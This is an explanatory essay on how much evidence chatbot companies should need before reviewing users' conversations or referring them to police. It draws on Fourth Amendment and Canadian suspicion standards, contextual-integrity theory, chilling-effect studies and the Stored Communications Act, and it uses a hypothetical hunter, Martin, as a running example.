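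The liability argument is harder to answer, because vague wording does protect the company. If it promised to report every user who named a victim and a weapon, a bereaved family could use the promise against it after a missed case, and if it promised to report *only* such users, a man reported for less could complain. Wording such as "good-faith belief" lets the company defend both decisions. Cheon and colleagues reply that whoever sends a private conversation to the state has to justify doing so, and should therefore bear the consequences of an unclear boundary. Their reply follows from the baseline they chose, so it will not persuade a company that rejects that baseline.

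The companies' own alerts to relatives and friends are a better argument for disclosure. OpenAI tells adult users that its reviewers try to check each notice to a trusted contact in under an hour. Meta says it alerts parents when a teenager clearly refers in a conversation to hurting themselves, even in a subtle way. These alerts deal with self-harm, and violence against others may be harder to describe. But the companies could at least say who reads a flagged threat and how quickly, without helping an attacker.

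Some of the vagueness may not be deliberate. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) argue in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* that accountability at AI companies is spread among executives and system designers. If one group writes the safety notice and another writes the privacy policy, the two can easily become inconsistent without anyone intending it.

That kind of mismatch is easy to fix. Cheon and colleagues propose that a company add a sentence to its broad sharing clause, stating that it follows the criteria in its safety notice when it refers conversations. If OpenAI already follows its April notice, the sentence would not change its practice, but users would no longer have to guess which document applies to them.

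## Why should the evidence required rise at each step?

Under OpenAI's published wording, each step from reading to referral requires stronger signs of danger, but the company doesn't explain why. The usual argument is that reviewers often can't tell a harmless user from a dangerous one, so the company will sometimes treat harmless users the way it treats dangerous ones.

Suppose Martin is the deer hunter. If software flags his messages and nobody opens them, he loses nothing he would notice. A reviewer who opens them can't unlearn what she reads, but she must keep it confidential, and the worst she can do herself is close his account, which he can appeal. An investigator learns about the rest of his life too. Once the company calls the police, officers may search his home or arrest him, and the company can't take the messages back if it later decides it misread them.

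The company should therefore have stronger evidence before it takes a step that could harm Martin more. A later step isn't always worse in every respect. An in-depth investigation can reveal far more about him than a referral containing three messages. The referral still needs stronger evidence, because an officer can lock him up, while the investigator can only rate his risk.

There is also a practical reason to require little evidence before a reviewer can read a chat. Proof of danger can often be found only by reading, so a company can't always get it beforehand. In Martin's case, a reviewer has to read on to learn that he asked for help with a letter to an employment lawyer.

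A referral can also do the most good, since only the police can take the rifle away, but that benefit alone doesn't justify acting on weak evidence. The police prevent an attack only if Martin was going to carry one out, while their visit harms him either way. When the evidence is weak, most of the people harmed are hunters. This supports a higher threshold for referral than for reading, but it doesn't establish how much higher, and a deadlier threat could lower the threshold.

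### The proportionality principle and contextual integrity

Christopher Slobogin, an American law professor, proposed a similar rule for police searches in 1991. Under his proportionality principle, the more a search or seizure intrudes, the more certain the police must be that they will find evidence of wrongdoing. To search a house, they would need probable cause, the standard for arrests and search warrants. Milder measures would require less certainty.

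Slobogin takes the idea from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), in which the US Supreme Court let officers briefly stop and frisk people on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause, because a stop intrudes less than an arrest. He complains that the Court has applied this reasoning haphazardly ever since. *The Fourth Amendment’s Hidden Intrusion Doctrine*, an article on the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, argues that the justices also consider the degree of intrusion, without saying so, when they decide whether police have probable cause. Lawyers usually assume that probable cause takes the same amount of evidence whatever the police want to do.

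The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, whereas OpenAI is a company, and the harshest thing it can do on its own is close an account. It is therefore fair to let its staff read chats on weaker evidence than a detective would need. But this doesn't justify reporting a user to the police on weak evidence, because a report can give the police text that they would otherwise have needed a warrant to obtain.

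Slobogin's principle ties the evidence required to the intrusion but doesn't settle how to compare one intrusion with another. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps with that comparison. She developed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where the people being watched have kept nothing secret. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes every flow of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the condition under which it moves, such as confidentiality, consent or a judge's warrant. A flow that fits the norms of its setting doesn't violate privacy, however sensitive the information.

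A flow that breaks those norms is suspect, but Nissenbaum doesn't reject it automatically. She asks who gains and who loses, what happens to values such as freedom and fairness, and whether the new flow serves the purpose of the setting. Patients who fear their secrets will reach the wrong people may lie to doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. The same purpose, protecting health, can also be a reason to share a patient's information, as when a doctor reports a contagious disease to public health officials.

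In Martin's case, the recipient changes at human review and again at referral. Cheon and colleagues compare each stage with the original conversation instead of the previous stage, so that they don't miss a large change made in small steps. By the end, something Martin typed to a program late on a Tuesday has become evidence in a criminal case. Each step can look small on its own, because the investigator is a colleague of the first reviewer and the referral may contain only three more or less angry messages.

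The theory is weaker where norms are still forming, as they are for chatbots. If a chat is like a social media post, companies may monitor it under their own rules, but if it is like therapy or private email, confidentiality is the norm and disclosure needs a special reason. Cheon and colleagues prefer the second comparison because users often confide in chatbots and don't write chats for others to read. That seems right for Martin's outburst, but someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a spreadsheet isn't confiding in it.

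### When only software has read the chat

The software has to scan conversations before the company has any evidence about the people who wrote them. If a scan is a serious intrusion, the argument for rising thresholds fails at the first step, because companies would be intruding on hundreds of millions of people they don't suspect of anything.

In a 2005 newspaper article defending large-scale surveillance against terrorism, Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, wrote that machine processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not a sentient being and its sifting keeps most private data away from human readers. The Manhattan Institute's *Computers Can't Eavesdrop* likewise holds that eavesdropping may begin only when a person attends to the results.

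Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, replied on his TeachPrivacy blog that Posner had ignored the power a government gains by collecting everything, the risk of abuse, and the effect on what people dare to say. He also accused Posner of inconsistency, because the judge had ruled a year earlier that disclosing medical records would invade patients' privacy even if nobody could identify the patients. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Solove allows, because people were going to read the medical records.

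Posner's premise can also support stronger protection against the police. Under a controversial US doctrine, people who voluntarily disclose information to a third party lose constitutional protection for it. In *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, Tokson objects that internet companies mostly handle such data by machine, and concludes that someone whose data only machines have processed has lost no privacy and should keep the protection. He also reports that internet users distinguish sharply between disclosure to machines and to people. On this view, the important change for Martin comes when a human reviewer opens his chat.

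The US court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance draws the line slightly earlier. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, explains that the court lets software label and organise intercepted messages without the justification an analyst needs for a search. This freedom ends when the software presents information for a person to inspect or acts on that information itself. The court's example is an algorithm that puts an American on a no-fly list, which stops them from boarding even though nobody has read anything.

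A chatbot company's safety software can flag Martin's conversation for a reviewer, and ChatGPT will be able to end a chat without one. Stanley (2012), in *Computers vs. Humans*, argued for the American Civil Liberties Union that the real-world consequences of surveillance matter more than whether a person or a computer carries it out. Posner is therefore close to right about the great majority of chats, which the software doesn't flag, but wrong about those it does. If staff open every flagged chat, the score that triggers a flag is in practice the threshold for human review, so a company that sets it carelessly is being careless about which users' private conversations its staff will read.

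Reading a chat is a further step than flagging it, because people learn things from reading that a flag does not show. Sullivan makes this point about a US ruling on images that Google's software had reported as child sexual abuse material. Officials opened the files, learned more than the automated report contained, and used the new information to get a warrant to search the suspect's home.

### What people stop writing

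Scanning can also affect people the software never flags, because those who know about it may censor themselves. The best evidence dates from June 2013, when internet users learned from Snowden's disclosures how much the US National Security Agency (NSA) could see.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell about 19 percent, from about 2.78 million before the June 2013 surveillance disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards. Because readers might have been losing interest anyway, Penney also fitted separate trends to the months before and after the disclosures and measured the gap between them. He found an immediate fall of 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May.

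Wars in Gaza sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas in November 2012 and July 2014, which complicated the result. Without that article, views immediately fell by just under 25 percent, and the trend reversed from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a decline of about 26,000. With the article included, the trend didn't change significantly, so Penney's evidence for a sudden drop is better than his evidence for a lasting one.

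Even the sudden drop may be partly due to other events. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 could have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the fall look steeper. Anyone could have seen the news about the NSA, so Penney had no true control group, although he compared the articles with other security-related pages and with Wikipedia's most popular ones.

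Google searches show a similar effect. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), Marthews and Tucker followed 282 search terms in eleven countries before and after June 2013, using independent ratings of how sensitive each term was. In the 2015 revision, they report that users became less likely to search for terms they believed might get them into trouble with the US government. According to Penney, the average change was smaller than on Wikipedia. When Pew Research Center (2015) surveyed Americans, 25 percent of those who had heard of the surveillance programmes said they had changed their use of technology at least somewhat, and 17 percent said they had changed how they used search engines.

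Research on chatbot users is thinner. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) looked at women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Some feared that the government could subpoena their conversations about abortion or that the chatbot would flag them. Participants still shared sensitive details, and the study suggests that a chatbot's human-like manner gives users a false sense of intimacy. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a small group of people used a chatbot with a privacy panel, and several said afterwards that they had become more careful. One had started removing or faking private information. But leaving out a name or an address differs greatly from keeping quiet about a wish to hurt someone, and neither study tested how users react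 to learning that staff may read their chats or call the police.

The findings about state surveillance therefore apply only partly here. They may exaggerate the effect, because the NSA belongs to the government that people feared, whereas OpenAI reports about one in six million of its weekly users in a quarter. They may also understate it, because Martin's chats reveal what he thinks about at night, and he has more to lose if the wrong person reads them than a Wikipedia reader who reveals an interest in a topic. In a closer parallel, research cited by Cheon and colleagues found that fear of coercive intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. Some chatbot users probably hold back for similar reasons. They may include people whom a calm reply or a helpline number would have helped, though nobody knows how many.

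A chatbot company could find out more by using Penney's method on its own logs, for instance by counting how often users mentioned violent thoughts before and after the Florida arrest in September 2026. The result would depend on what users believe the threshold is, even if they are wrong, so a company that reports very few people but keeps its criteria vague may frighten users almost as much as one that reports many.

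### Consent, discretion and one high bar

Companies can't fully justify all of this by pointing out that users accepted the terms of service. Nissenbaum argued in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) that such consent assumes people can understand every relevant fact when they agree, which she considers impossible. Her later work treats consent as only one of many conditions that can govern a flow of information. Martin may have agreed that the company can share his data if it believes in good faith that this is necessary, but the terms didn't specify how much evidence it would require. The people he writes about, such as his wife and his supervisor, haven't agreed to any of this.

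An adult who has read OpenAI's April notice and keeps chatting has less reason to feel betrayed by a reviewer than someone who expected complete confidentiality. But that consent doesn't make weak evidence of danger any stronger.

The law professor Anthony Amsterdam raised a more troubling objection in 1974, when he warned that a sliding scale for police searches would produce "more slide than scale". If the evidence required depends on how intrusive each search is, officers can't know the rule in advance, and judges reviewing a search afterward will tend to approve it. OpenAI already calls its criteria "flexible", and companies are more exposed to this danger than police are because usually no judge reviews their decisions.

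A company can raise the threshold in a few fixed steps rather than on a sliding scale. It can write down what evidence each step needs and require staff to record their reasons before they go further. US intelligence analysts work under a similar rule and must have a recorded justification based on facts before they search certain stores of intercepted messages. The *Texas Law Review* note describes the FBI's record of breaking its search rules as "especially egregious", so written reasons are of limited use unless someone independent checks them.

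The remaining alternative is a single high threshold, under which nobody may read a chat unless the evidence would already justify calling the police. This rule would be easy to state and would keep strangers out of most conversations. But until someone reads a chat, the only evidence is the software's output. The company would have to either ignore every user whose messages were ambiguous, including Van Rootselaar, or report users to the police based on that output alone.

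A demanding rule also tempts people to avoid it by relabeling what they do. Slobogin complains that because probable cause is hard to meet, US courts often rule that a milder police method isn't a search, so police can use it without meeting any threshold. A chatbot company could likewise call its reading of chats "quality control." Google's reviewers already read some Gemini chats to improve the service, without suspecting anyone.

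Supporters of a single high threshold are right, however, to worry about how many people are affected. Suppose that software flagged one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Staff would read the conversations of 120,000 people every week, which is more than 1.5 million readings a quarter. The company referred about 200 people in a quarter. One reading does much less harm than one police visit, but all those readings could do more harm in total than 200 visits. The threshold for human review should therefore be higher than the harm of a single reading would justify.

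## What do the legal standards of suspicion mean, and can they be put in numbers?

A company that wants fixed steps instead of a sliding scale can find some in criminal law. Police need a certain amount of evidence to stop someone in the street and more to arrest them, and courts have argued for decades over how much is enough. These rules bind the state, so a company can use them only as models.

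### From a hunch to proof

An officer who thinks a man looks suspicious but can't say why has a hunch. She may keep watching him or ask him a question he is free to ignore, but she may not detain him. A reviewer who finds Martin's messages creepy but can't point to a particular line is in much the same position.

Reasonable suspicion requires facts that the officer can name. In *Terry v. Ohio*, the case behind Slobogin's principle, a Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past a shop and looking in the window, about a dozen times in all, and then confer with a third man. None of that is a crime, but the detective could list what had made him suspect a robbery, and that was enough for a brief stop. To frisk someone, an officer must also reasonably believe that the person is armed, as the National Constitution Center explains.

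Under section 2703(d) of title 18 of the US Code, a judge can order a company to hand over some stored electronic records if the government offers "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. The wording is similar to *Terry*, but the facts have to show that the records matter to the case, not that the account's owner did anything wrong, so a victim's records can qualify as easily as a suspect's.

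Probable cause is the standard for arrests and search warrants. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received an anonymous letter predicting that a couple would bring drugs home from Florida by car, and confirmed enough of the couple's travel to believe it. The Supreme Court upheld the search warrant and described probable cause as a "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. Despite its name, the standard doesn't require guilt to be more likely than not. An appeals court in Washington called this "somewhat perplexing", according to *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), a report on a survey of judges.

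A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* explains that jurors must be "firmly convinced" of guilt and should acquit if they see a "real possibility" of innocence. Civil courts use two standards that fall between probable cause and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Most lawsuits over money require a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not, while ending someone's parental rights requires clear and convincing evidence.

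By Saturday evening, an officer who had all of Martin's messages could list a threat against a particular man, a rifle, and a question about when a late shift ends. That would probably justify stopping Martin outside the warehouse to question him. Probable cause for an arrest is harder to establish, partly because there must be a crime to arrest him for. Most American adults may buy a rifle, and words typed only to a chatbot may not count as a threat in law. An arrest depends on what Martin has already done or begun, but the company wants to know what he will do next week. If it copied the arrest standard word for word, it could not report someone who was clearly about to attack but had not yet broken the law.

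### Canada's possibility and probability

The difference between the two police standards is clearer in Canadian law, where reasonable grounds to suspect require a reasonable *possibility* of crime, and reasonable grounds to believe, the standard for an arrest, require a *probability*.

In *R. v. Chehil* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of Mandeep Chehil, who had taken an overnight flight from Vancouver to Halifax. Officers checking the passenger list noticed that he had paid cash for a one-way ticket, had been among the last to buy one, was travelling alone and had checked a single bag. They had a dog sniff the bag, the dog signalled drugs, and the officers arrested Chehil and found three kilograms of cocaine. The trial judge had weighed the facts about the journey one at a time and decided that they didn't justify suspicion. The Supreme Court ruled that the judge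 should have weighed them together, and that they did justify suspicion when combined, even though every one of them could also be true of an innocent traveller.

The judgment also sets limits that a chatbot company could adopt. Officers must suspect a particular person, not just an activity, because a description that fits too many innocent people would permit almost random searches. "Asks a chatbot about shootings" is too broad because it also fits crime novelists. Officers must base their suspicion on what the person does, so ethnicity can't count. They must also weigh anything that points towards innocence, though they needn't look for it. Under that rule, a reviewer would have to count Thursday's letter to the employment lawyer in Martin's favour.

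Skolnik (2016), in *The Suspicious Distinction between Reasonable Suspicion and Reasonable Grounds to Believe*, doubts that the distinction between possibility and probability is useful. He has a point, because almost anything is possible, and a reviewer who reported Martin just because he could possibly attack would have to report nearly everyone else too. The Canadian court answers that the standard is rigorous because it requires facts that a judge can check afterwards. A company that adopted the wording without that check would have a weaker standard.

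### When a tip is enough

An automated flag resembles a tip to the police. In both cases, someone has to decide whether to act on a warning from a source that didn't witness a crime or can't explain the basis for the warning. Three US Supreme Court decisions deal with tips from callers the police couldn't identify.

In *Alabama v. White* (1990), a caller said that a woman was carrying cocaine and would leave an apartment building at a certain time, get into a particular car and drive to a named motel. The police watched her do roughly that before they stopped her. The Court called the case "close" but accepted the stop because someone who could predict her movements probably knew her affairs. Such a person still might not know whether she was carrying cocaine.

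In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young black man in a plaid shirt was standing at a bus stop with a gun. Officers found three black males there, frisked the one in a plaid shirt, who was 15, and took a gun from his pocket. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held the frisk unlawful, although the tip had been right about the shirt, the bus stop and the gun. A tip has to be reliable "in its assertion of illegality", and anyone walking past could have described the shirt. The caller had made no predictions, and nothing showed how he or she knew about the gun.

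The Court judged the officers' suspicion by what they knew before the search, so finding the gun didn't help justify it. By the same standard, OpenAI's decision not to report Van Rootselaar in June 2025 would be judged by what its reviewers could see that month, not by the killings the following February.

Florida also asked for a weaker test whenever a tip mentioned a firearm. The Court refused, because anyone with a grudge could then have an enemy searched with one phone call. It did not decide whether a report of a bomb would need the same support. The worry about grudges applies to chatbots too, since an angry former partner who knows a user's password could type a threat into the account.

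By contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a traffic stop in *Navarette v. California* (2014), and lawyers have widely read the ruling as lowering the evidence needed for reasonable suspicion. A woman told emergency services that a silver pickup truck had run her off the road, and gave its number plate. About 18 minutes later, an officer found the truck 19 miles further south. He followed it for about five minutes, saw nothing wrong with the driving, and stopped it. The officers then smelled marijuana and found 30 pounds of it.

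Five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the stop. They reasoned that the caller had described something that happened to her, had apparently called soon afterwards, and had used an emergency line that can record and trace callers, which might deter a liar. They also reasoned that forcing a car off the road looks like drunk driving. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, argued that anyone who had seen the truck could have described it and invented the rest. Courthouse News reports his further argument that a driver drunk enough to swerve once would soon swerve again, so the five uneventful minutes made the tip less credible. He wrote that the driver in such a case will "almost always" turn out to be sober, in a passage the Cato Institute reprints.

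With a flag, nobody has to ask whether the caller made the story up, because the software matches words that somebody really typed into Martin's account. But like the description of the plaid shirt, the match only helps identify the source. It doesn't show that the writer means to hurt anyone. A reviewer needs support that bears on the danger itself, such as a later message about the rifle. Another angry message would be weaker support, since harmless people also stay angry for days.

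When a company reports a user, the police receive a second tip, this time from a known business that they can call back. Courts trust known informants more than anonymous ones and give extra weight to detailed, first-hand accounts, so Anthropic weakened its report in San Francisco by leaving out the messages.

### How a court tests a drug dog

An error rate is more informative about software than any comparison with a caller. The closest legal precedent is *Florida v. Harris* (2013), which concerned a drug-detection dog named Aldo. An officer stopped Clayton Harris's truck over an expired number plate, and Aldo signalled drugs at the driver's door. The officer searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, the same officer stopped him again and Aldo signalled at the same door,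 but this time the officer found nothing of interest.

Florida's highest court ruled that the police must produce records of how often a dog had been wrong in the field. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling. Field records leave out the drugs a dog misses, because nobody searches the car, and they can count a correct alert as an error, because the dog may have smelled drugs that were no longer there. The Court therefore preferred tests in which the examiner knows where the drugs are. A good result in such a test can establish probable cause, as long as the defendant can challenge the training, the test or the particular alert.

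A company can run a similar test by giving its software conversations that people have already labelled as threatening or harmless. The Court stressed that a dog detects an odour rather than a drug, and the software likewise detects violent language rather than an intention. An examiner testing a dog can hide cocaine in one car and leave the next one clean, but nobody can collect a thousand angry messages and know which of their writers would have attacked someone. The test can therefore show how well the software recognises threatening text, but the company can judge how well it recognises dangerous people only from what reviewers and police later learn.

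The Canadian court asked for more than the US court did. It considered field results as useful as controlled tests, told handlers to keep records, and warned that a search method can't be reasonable if it catches "an inordinate number of innocent individuals". The Canadian approach is the better model for chatbots. Field records have the gaps that the US court described, but only they provide any evidence about intent.

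The order of events also differs. Canadian officers need reasonable suspicion before they use the dog. In Chehil's case, the facts about his ticket came first, and together with the dog's alert they justified the arrest. EPIC, a US privacy group, would go further and require probable cause before the state uses imperfect detection methods that are likely to expose lawful private conduct. Chatbot companies scan every conversation with software, so a flag often arrives with no earlier suspicion to support it. Such a flag gives a reviewer something to check, but it strengthens the case against Martin much less than it would if there were already substantial evidence against him.

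### What judges answer when someone asks for a percentage

A company that wants to set its software's threshold at "reasonable suspicion" needs to know what score that is. For *Burdens of Proof*, McCauliff (1982) sent a questionnaire to every federal judge in the United States, asking how certain a decision-maker must be, from zero to 100 percent, to meet each of nine standards, and 195 judges filled it in. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* reports a similar survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, conducted at training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

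| Standard | Average in McCauliff | Average in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* | Standard deviation in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | 42% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | 45% | 50% | 16.6 points |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55% | 54% | 5.4 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 73% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90% | 90% | 7.0 points |

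The averages rise in the expected order, and the figure for reasonable doubt barely changed in thirty years. But the standard deviation, which measures how far the answers spread around the average, is largest for reasonable suspicion. If the answers followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the judges would have put that standard between 20 and 65 percent. A flag with a 35 percent chance of being right would meet the average threshold for reasonable suspicion in McCauliff's survey but not in the later one.

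Judges agree only slightly more on probable cause. The judges in McCauliff's survey placed it anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. Their average for "reasonable cause" was lower, although the Supreme Court treats the two as the same standard. One judge left out reasonable suspicion because he had "never heard of this one". In the later survey, probable cause was close to a preponderance of the evidence, even though the law treats it as a lower standard. Judges therefore disagree most about the standards that govern stops, searches and arrests, which are also the ones a chatbot company would most want to copy.

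These surveys have weaknesses. McCauliff's respondents chose to reply, and several told her that they don't think in percentages or that a figure means nothing without a specific case. The later survey sampled whichever judges attended the conferences. Neither survey tested whether a judge who answers "40 percent" really approves searches at that level of evidence.

### Why courts won't fix the figure

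The US Supreme Court said in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) that probable cause is "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages", because it depends on all the circumstances. Richard Posner, the judge who defended machine surveillance, wrote in 1988 that numerical probabilities help investors and gamblers but are unlikely to help jurors. Many courts are wary of explaining the standards even in words. Newman (2019) finds it "astonishing" that appeals courts have cautioned trial judges against explaining reasonable doubt to juries at all.

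Some of the caution about putting numbers on these standards is well founded. A judge who defined proof beyond a reasonable doubt as 95 percent certainty would be telling jurors that they may convict despite a one-in-twenty chance that the defendant is innocent. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe warned in 1971 that jurors who heard such a figure would settle for less certainty than they should.

A percentage can also mislead if it measures how sure a reviewer feels. The philosopher Susan Haack argues in *The Embedded Epistemologist* (2017) that standards of proof concern how well the evidence supports a conclusion, not how sure anyone feels. A juror who is certain of a man's guilt because of something she heard outside the courtroom must still vote to acquit if the evidence presented in court doesn't prove it. Similarly, a reviewer might feel 90 percent sure about Martin because he reminds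 her of Van Rootselaar, even though his messages support only a modest suspicion.

In 2004, an appeals court in Washington reviewed a case in which a robbery victim had identified a teenager and rated her certainty at seven or eight out of ten. There was no other evidence against him. The court overturned the finding of guilt by two votes to one. It relied partly on *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, a 1971 article by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan that surveyed judges, who generally said that proof beyond a reasonable doubt required a higher probability than that. The dissenting judge called the attempt to put numbers on the standard "a search for fool's gold". The court was probably right to doubt the evidence, but a witness's rating of her own confidence isn't the probability that the defendant is guilty. Similarly, a classifier's score of 0.8 doesn't mean there is an 80 percent chance that a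 user is dangerous. It may mean only that his text closely resembles the threats the company used to train the software.

A company has better reasons than a jury to use numbers. Jurors decide one case, but a company makes the same kind of judgment thousands of times and can count how often it was right. Numbers may also change people's decisions when rewording a standard does not. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes mock trials with students in which Kagehiro and Stanton (1985) found that rewording the legal definition of the burden of proof had no effect on verdicts. When they instead set the burden at 51, 71 or 91 percent, acquittals rose with the percentage. A company could therefore leave the decision about Martin to a reviewer's judgment and still set a numerical target for how many of its referrals should turn out to be justified.

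### Can a score be suspicion on its own?

Suppose a company knew from thorough testing of its software that 40 percent of users with scores like Martin's went on to attack someone. (No company has published such a figure.) Could the company report Martin without anyone reading his chats?

US courts have generally refused to treat a statistic about a group as suspicion of one of its members. If four in ten cars on a certain road carried drugs, the police still couldn't search whichever car came next. The usual explanation is that suspicion must be individual, so it has to rest on something about this driver. But officers' own suspicions also rely on patterns, which makes the refusal look less principled. The detective in *Terry* relied on the pattern that men who keep peering into a shop may be planning to rob it, and he had never measured how often it holds. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor,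 argued similarly in *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion* (2012) that search warrants, tips and brief stops already depend on predictions, so a computer's forecast isn't entirely new to the law.

Simmons (2016), in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure*, is more enthusiastic, arguing that algorithms could judge reasonable suspicion and probable cause far more accurately than people do, so that the police would stop fewer innocent people. He also sees obstacles: the software must not rely on race, it must take account of the individual, and the courts would have to put numbers on their standards before anyone could compare a score with them. The surveys suggest that the courts are far from meeting that last condition.

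Michael Rich is more cautious in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016), which studies programs that search government data for people who are probably committing crimes. An ordinary database supplies facts, such as a man's previous arrests, and an officer decides what they mean. These programs also assess whether the facts point to crime, which only people used to do. Rich writes that if a program's output isn't enough by itself, it has to be weighed along with all the other circumstances.

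His approach fits chatbots well, because a score can reflect only the data used to calculate it. If that data doesn't include Martin mentioning deer, the score can't account for the hunting season. A reviewer might find the hunting trip in an earlier chat, and an officer could ask Martin about it. The argument holds even if the score is accurate. If 40 percent of users with Martin's score were dangerous, somebody who read the chats might still be able to tell which users weren't.

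The data behind the score matter too. A score calculated from Martin's threat and his rifle is based on things he did, while one calculated from his age, his postcode and how late he stays up would be the same for thousands of men who had never threatened anybody. Under *Chehil*, the police could consider the threat and the rifle, but a resemblance to other people would be too general. A company that can't say which kind of data produced a score can't show that its suspicion is individual, however well the software performed in testing. *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms*, an article about predictive policing at the US border, accepts that such programs may improve accuracy but warns that they could dilute reasonable suspicion and increase unintended discrimination.

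A score alone therefore seems to be acceptable grounds for human review, but it is a poor basis for a referral. The company already has the text and a person can read it in minutes, so the company gains little by skipping the review.

Reading more doesn't remove the problem, however. Ferguson's *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (2015) argues that courts developed reasonable suspicion for officers who met strangers and knew only what they could see. An officer who can look up a stranger's history may find enough suspicious facts to justify stopping almost anyone.

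An in-depth investigation of a chatbot account carries the same risk. Over two years, many harmless users will have asked about a gun, raged about a boss and wanted to know when a building closes. An investigator who collects those three messages can list specific facts that would seem to satisfy *Terry*, so she should also have to explain what connects them. Martin wrote about the rifle and the late shift on the same day, four days after he threatened a man at the warehouse where he used to work. If he had asked about the rifle two years earlier, the same list of facts would justify much less suspicion.

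## When does present law allow or require a company to disclose a chat?

Suppose an investigator has explained what connects Martin's messages, and the company wants to call the police. In the United States, the main law on whether it may do so is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act forbids companies that offer communication or data-storage services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of users' messages, and users can sue over violations. Some of its exceptions require no evidence of danger.

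The Act hardly restricts the steps before disclosure. Its ban on unauthorized access to stored messages exempts the service provider, so a company can scan chats and have staff read them without any evidence against the user. A related law restricts intercepting messages in transit, but de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, lists exceptions for consent and the ordinary course of business, which leave companies considerable freedom to monitor chats.

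### From no evidence to actual knowledge

A company may disclose a message if the person who wrote it lawfully consents, whatever the message contains. Companies usually rely on their privacy policies for this consent, and de Mello Barreto notes frequent doubts about whether that is legally sufficient. If it is, Anthropic's clause about sharing information "at our sole discretion" would make the Act's other tests almost irrelevant to a Claude user. A court could reasonably ask for more specific consent, since few people have read the clause.

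The exception for protecting the provider lets a company disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property, for example against a user trying to hack its servers, even if nobody is in danger. Some companies' policies also cover other people's property, but the exception doesn't, so a company that reported a plan to burn down somebody else's warehouse would have to rely on consent or another exception.

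A further exception covers messages that a company obtained inadvertently and that appear to relate to a crime. It fits poorly with deliberate screening, because a reviewer who opens a flagged chat is looking for such messages. It fits better if a contractor checking the quality of a chatbot's answers comes across Martin's outburst. Even then, the exception may not apply, because a threat typed only to a chatbot may not be a crime.

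The emergency exception is the natural basis for reporting a violent threat. A company may give a government body communications that relate to an emergency if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay.

When Congress added this exception in 2001, it required the company's belief to be reasonable and the danger to be immediate. It dropped both requirements the following year, though de Mello Barreto's summary still describes the older test. As a result, a reviewer who honestly misreads a joke as a murder plan may now send the chats to the police without naming the specific facts that police need even for a street stop.

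The remaining conditions still limit disclosure to some extent. After Tuesday's outburst alone, few reviewers could honestly say there was an emergency that could not wait. Anthropic's referral in San Francisco also fits poorly with the phrase "without delay", because it came more than three and a half days after the message, although the company may have formed its belief only shortly before it called. Anthropic gained little under the Act by withholding the man's messages, because the Act defines the contents of a communication to include its "substance, purport, or meaning". Telling the officers that he intended to kill employees therefore probably disclosed contents too.

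Hardly anyone checks how companies use this exception. The attorney general must tell Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department received information about under it, and must summarise the basis for disclosure in investigations that closed without charges. These summaries are close to a record of false alarms, but they leave out reports that companies make directly to local police.

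Companies are required to report mainly child sexual abuse material. Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, a provider with actual knowledge of an apparent violation must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Since 2024, the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a minor into sex. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000, or $1 million for a repeat offence. The statute expressly doesn't require companies to search for violations.

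A company has "actual knowledge" if it knows of facts that make the violation apparent. It doesn't have to show that a child is in immediate danger, even though the term sounds stricter than "good faith". Congress could set such a clear rule because possessing the image is itself the crime. Martin's messages are at most evidence of a crime he may commit later, which a reviewer can't recognise in the same way.

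### Does the Act cover chatbots?

Congress wrote the Act for email and for businesses that paid outside firms to store and process their data. It applies to "electronic communication services", which let users send and receive messages, and "remote computing services", which offer storage or computer processing to the public. As of spring 2026, no reported decision had directly addressed whether chatbot conversations are protected, according to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026).

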